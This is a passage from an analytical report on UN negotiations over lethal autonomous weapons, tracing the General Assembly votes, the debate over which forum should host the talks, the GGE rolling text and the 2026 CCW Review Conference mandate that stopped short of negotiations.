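The six opponents were Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey abstained. The United States had voted for both earlier resolutions.

Its delegation explained the change on 4 November, two days before the postponed committee vote. According to the UN Transcripts record, it said that two paragraphs did not reflect what states had agreed in the CCW. One requested that the elements be completed with a view to negotiations. The other welcomed the GGE's "substantial progress" and described the rolling text, the chair's running draft, as a "significant milestone". The delegation also objected to the sponsors' endorsement of the New York consultations,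 which it called "not helpful", and to their wish to return to the subject in 2026 before the outcome of the CCW's Review Conference was known.

The complaint about negotiations concerned language that was new in 2025. The other complaints explain less, because the United States had voted in 2024 for the resolution that created the consultations, and both earlier resolutions had also put the subject on the following year's agenda. The United States also still supported the GGE. In October 2025 the United States (2025) called it "the best forum" for work on these weapons and praised its "significant progress", much as the sponsors had.

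A broader change in American policy probably contributed. The United States also switched from yes to no on the Assembly's resolution on military AI, arguing that it could lead to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connected that vote with President Donald Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. The delegation did not argue against the autonomous weapons resolution on these grounds, so the link between the two votes is an inference. In 2024 the sponsors had accepted a weaker text because the United States opposed negotiations, and it had voted for the resolution. In 2025 they dropped the consultations altogether, but the United States still voted no.

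### The case for each forum

Supporters of the Assembly point first to its near-universal membership. Minor notes that Caribbean and Pacific states have shown strong interest in regulation, but many are outside the CCW or have no mission in Geneva. Britain, speaking for the 15 states that want negotiations to stay in the CCW, invited states outside the convention to join it or observe the GGE. Either step would let them speak, but observers have no part in decisions, and small foreign ministries would still have to find someone to send.

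The stronger argument for negotiating in the General Assembly is that no state has a veto there, so a majority could set a deadline, choose a starting text and decide that the result would be a treaty. Minor expects the states that have blocked results in Geneva to go on doing so, and warns that the CCW's parties could renew their discussions indefinitely. Ireland complained in November 2025 that the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body that also works by consensus, had been unable to negotiate for almost 30 years.

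Defenders of the CCW reply that a treaty on weapons needs the states that make and use them, and that these states already take part in the GGE. India and Israel, like Russia, value the convention for balancing military necessity against humanitarian concerns. Britain's group argues that the GGE offers the best chance of rules that all states can accept. The GGE also brings together diplomats, lawyers and military experts who have worked on the subject for years. A second set of talks could repeat their work or lead states to hold back concessions in Geneva.

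Events in 2025 do not support the fear that talks in New York would disrupt the GGE. After the May consultations, 42 states said in September that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and by October even the United States was reporting significant progress in Geneva. But two days of consultations are a weak test, because full treaty negotiations would compete much more directly with the GGE for staff, money and political attention.

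Having military powers take part is most useful if they might accept a result. China still says it would negotiate a treaty once states have agreed on a definition, but Russia still opposes any new rules. Consensus benefits a government with Russia's position because it lets that government block new rules without leaving the talks.

### Landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade

States have left a consensus forum before. When talks in the CCW produced only restrictions on anti-personnel landmines, a group of governments negotiated a complete ban elsewhere and concluded it in 1997. Another group did the same in 2008 for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. Egypt and Pakistan still object that both treaties were negotiated outside the UN, an objection that an Assembly process would avoid.

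The bans appear to have influenced some states that did not join. Singapore thinks blanket bans may be counterproductive, but it stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in November 2008, shortly before the second treaty opened for signature. India also has a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines. These are modest steps, and neither country has given up the right to use the weapons.

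In 2025 the weakness of treaties without the major military powers became clear. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were leaving the landmine ban, and Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions. They argued that they could not accept limits on their own defence while Russia accepted none, and Lithuania accused Russia of using both weapons extensively in Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers could come under the same pressure, or perhaps more, because a state that gave up a new and improving technology would not know how large a disadvantage it was accepting.

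The CCW's record on landmines shows the opposite trade-off. India and Pakistan have not joined the ban, but both are bound by the CCW protocol that restricts how armies use mines. India says it has stopped producing mines that detectors cannot find and has made its existing ones detectable. The protocol therefore changed the practice of a large military power outside the ban, but it still allows India to lay mines.

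The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for international sales of conventional weapons, is the closer precedent for the Assembly. States negotiated it at UN conferences that required consensus, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. The treaty entered into force in 2014 and had 117 parties by November 2025.

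That manoeuvre required a finished treaty that almost every government would accept. The GGE had only a draft of elements, and the governments resisting negotiations included some of the largest military powers. Adoption by vote also did not guarantee that states would join. The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but never became a party, and Russia says it does not intend to join. Iran still rejects appeals for more states to join, citing the lack of consensus.

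## The deadline year: the 2026 vote and the Geneva review conference

The GGE had two week-long sessions left when 2026 began, one in March and one ending on 4 September. Its mandate would then run out, and the CCW's Review Conference in November would decide what came next. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, had compiled the rolling text from states' proposals in 2024. Most of the arguments in 2026 were about the text's wording or what states should do with it.

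### The rolling text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, defines a lethal autonomous weapons system by its ability to "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still qualifies if an operator has set the parameters of the target, so the definition covers a loitering munition that searches for tanks. The word "lethal" stayed in the name, as India, Israel and Russia had insisted in 2021, but the definition also covers weapons that a force can use without killing anyone. It does not settle Palestine's objection about the operator who presses a key without considering the target.

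The text contains four prohibitions. States may not:

- use autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with humanitarian law for some other reason;
- use them if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack, as the law requires;
- direct them against civilians or civilian objects;
- make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures.

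The first and third restate existing law. The second resembles the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, though it refers to what humanitarian law already requires. The fourth goes furthest, because humanitarian law mainly regulates how armies use weapons, and much less who makes or sells them. The ICRC's other proposed ban, on weapons that target people, is missing. The nearest provision is a recommendation to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects" to spare civilians.

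All other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the situation-dependent judgement that the United States prefers with the control that many other states demand. For the crew of the loitering munition, it would mean limits on the type of target, the time, the area and the number of strikes, and a way to deactivate the weapon. The munition could not significantly change its own mission without a human, "including through real-time machine learning". That provision addresses the fear of software that rewrites itself, which Guterres and Spoljaric had expressed in 2023. But states "should" take these measures, whereas most of the prohibitions are unconditional.

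### Seventy-six states

The number of states ready to negotiate from the rolling text rose from 42 in September 2025 to 46 by the end of that year and 76 by 4 September 2026, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. In March 2026, 26 countries joined, some through a statement by the African Group.

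Seventy of the 76 states were parties to the CCW, enough in principle to call a negotiating conference under Article 8. Panama suggested exploring that option in September. But 47 of the states had signed a joint statement, read out by Brazil, promising to work for "a consensus outcome", and some of the 76 had never said the result should be legally binding. The 26 most active delegations in March were also more divided than the total suggests: 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

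All these declarations referred to versions of the text that existed before the last session began to cut it.

### What the group cut in September

On 3 September In den Bosch circulated a revised draft of the group's final report. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, he said he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because he could not find a suitable verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" would have made existing obligations look optional. He left the matter to "future negotiations on a possible instrument".

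Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted that the draft did not mention the risks of transferring such weapons. South Korea, Canada and France could accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum for moving forward and warned that more cuts could endanger the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable".

The group diluted it further in the remaining day and a half, and Brazil and Switzerland accepted the result. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records a preparatory committee held the following week. Brazil complained there that the final report no longer recognised the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The ICRC (2026) had asked delegations in August to keep all four paragraphs of prohibitions. Brazil also said that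 every earlier version had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, and that these references had disappeared. It was not quite right about the earlier versions, since the December text does not use those words. But Armenia had praised the safeguards on reliability in the draft of 3 September, so at least that reference was removed in the last hours. France said that limits on a weapon changing its own mission were also missing, and Panama and Cuba regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Austria blamed last-minute demands by "a few delegations", without naming them.

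The report kept a definition, a statement that humanitarian law applies, a requirement for "control and human judgment", and measures on risk and accountability. France and Spain said it preserved the two-tier approach, while Cuba said it did not. They disagreed partly about what counts as a tier. The report kept the two-tier structure, but its first tier only repeats existing law, which offers little to a state that wanted new prohibitions.

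In den Bosch also put his reading of the definition on record before the group adopted it. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the test is what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. He explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning a group the attackers themselves have identified. A munition sent against one particular column of tanks might therefore fall outside the definition, but it falls inside if the crew tells it to attack any tank of a certain type and it chooses among them. Colombia later said that future work should build on these explanations as well as on the report.

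States reached consensus on the wording but did not agree on what they had accepted. Turkey recorded a narrower reading, in which every "must" in the text referred to obligations a state already had, and said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

The chair dated the adoption Friday 4 September, but news agencies reported the agreement on Saturday. He had "stopped the clock" on Friday afternoon, a diplomatic device for finishing late without formally missing a deadline. The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. It did not recommend negotiations, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text a sufficient foundation for starting them.

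### The vote of 29 October

The draft of the Assembly's yearly resolution, L.37, now called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons, a step that the GGE had left out. The First Committee approved it on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a legal advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number in favour.

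Because this was a committee vote, it is not strictly comparable with the previous year's plenary vote of 164 to 6 on resolution 80/57. Still, support hardly changed even though the sponsors had replaced "with a view to future negotiations" with a direct call to begin them. The word "instrument" helps to explain this, because a government could vote for the draft and then argue in Geneva for a political declaration. The vote shows very wide support for negotiating an instrument, but a smaller, unknown number of governments wanted it to be a treaty.

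The Review Conference opened 18 days later. There, an objection from Israel, Russia or the United States alone could defeat the same request.

### Two plans for a negotiation

Two proposals for a new mandate were already circulating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, published his own version, which provided for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the 30 days.

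Both plans included negotiations and a protocol, the two terms that mattered most to supporters of a treaty. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline and said states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified. Panama had said in September that if the conference merely renewed the old mandate, the group should meet for at most five days a year.

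The number of days was not the main obstacle, since the United States had itself asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions a year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It wanted to use the time to work out how existing law applies.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November. According to Løvold, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), reported that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The parties had failed to confirm the same kind of rules in 2023. Much of the bargaining then took place in private.

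A clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week, and about a dozen states backed the faster timetable. At the mid-point, 98 states favoured binding rules, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the drafts nevertheless moved steadily away from what those states wanted.

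| Time | Wording under discussion | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a binding "protocol" by 2028 | Starting point: a treaty |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" | Both key terms in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" | Still a protocol, but new prohibitions become optional |
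| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol" | A treaty becomes only the likely outcome |
| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption disappears |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left open |
| About 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiation, and no stated content |

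Løvold is the only source for the intermediate steps, but other reports support the start and the end of the sequence. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to AFP in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Reuters reported that the talks ended after 4 a.m., following hours of wrangling over a handful of words.

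In an ordinary vote, the majority would have had no reason to make these concessions. Under consensus, each side's bargaining position depended on what it would lose if the talks failed. The GGE's mandate was ending, so without a decision the supporters of a treaty would have had no further work on the subject in the CCW. Russia considered existing law sufficient and could accept having no new text, so it could reject one wording after another and wait for a weaker one. But failure also carried a risk for Russia. In September it had told the preparatory committee that discussing these weapons in another forum would be "counterproductive", and a collapse in Geneva would have given its opponents their best argument for doing so. That probably explains why Russia accepted a mandate for "an instrument" at all.

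States also argued over the verb more than its legal effect warranted, since they have "elaborated" treaties before. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. Supporters of a treaty lost more with the removal of the noun "protocol" and the reference to prohibitions, because the mandate now specified neither the form of the result nor its content.

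The new mandate was still a step forward from that of 2023, because the parties now asked for an instrument and not just elements of one.

The parties gave themselves until 2028. They will have to decide the text's legal force themselves, by consensus, at a later CCW meeting, where any party can again refuse a protocol. The question will therefore probably stay open until the two years are nearly over.

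### The Russian and American reasons

Russia told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Its reasons had not changed since the Assembly first took up the subject. It said the renewed GGE "should remain a forum for discussions". This position is consistent with a refusal to negotiate, whatever the result might be. In November delegates gave Løvold a more tactical explanation. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

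In its September statement, the United States was much more positive about the GGE's work. It praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgment, but said the group needed more time to clarify how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It also proposed that states share information about their own practice, which it said would inform "the elaboration of an instrument". The final mandate used almost the same phrase ten weeks later.

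Løvold holds both governments responsible for the outcome, but the evidence against Russia is stronger. In his account of the last hours, he names only Russia as objecting to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Reuters names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

Other governments also had doubts, though these three tend to get more attention. India wanted the group to continue its deliberations and to compare how states apply the agreed elements at home. Singapore told the preparatory committee that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed outside it. Japan asked for rules that could "command consensus". Because Russia objected, governments like these did not have to say how far they would have gone.

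### Reactions

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the mandate a "significant achievement". But she admitted that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026, according to the Associated Press in Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Thöni said the result proved that diplomacy could still work in a deeply divided world. He expected the talks to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate. His interpretation matches the two-tier approach in outline, but it does not bind the parties, who had just deleted the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

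Campaigners saw the outcome as a defeat. Stop Killer Robots said the "watered-down mandate" set no clear path to a binding instrument, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing" while the technology was "racing ahead". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, said states had decided that it was enough to talk for a fourteenth year while these weapons enabled atrocities. In October, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject a mandate without a specified outcome, and by that test the 98 governments should have refused the text. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse", which suggests why they might have accepted it.

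Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should now be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Løvold wrote that governments serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. But not all supporters of binding rules want to leave the CCW. In September, South Africa had called for a clear negotiating mandate and, in the same statement, warned against moving the issue out of the CCW because competing forums could deepen the divisions between states.
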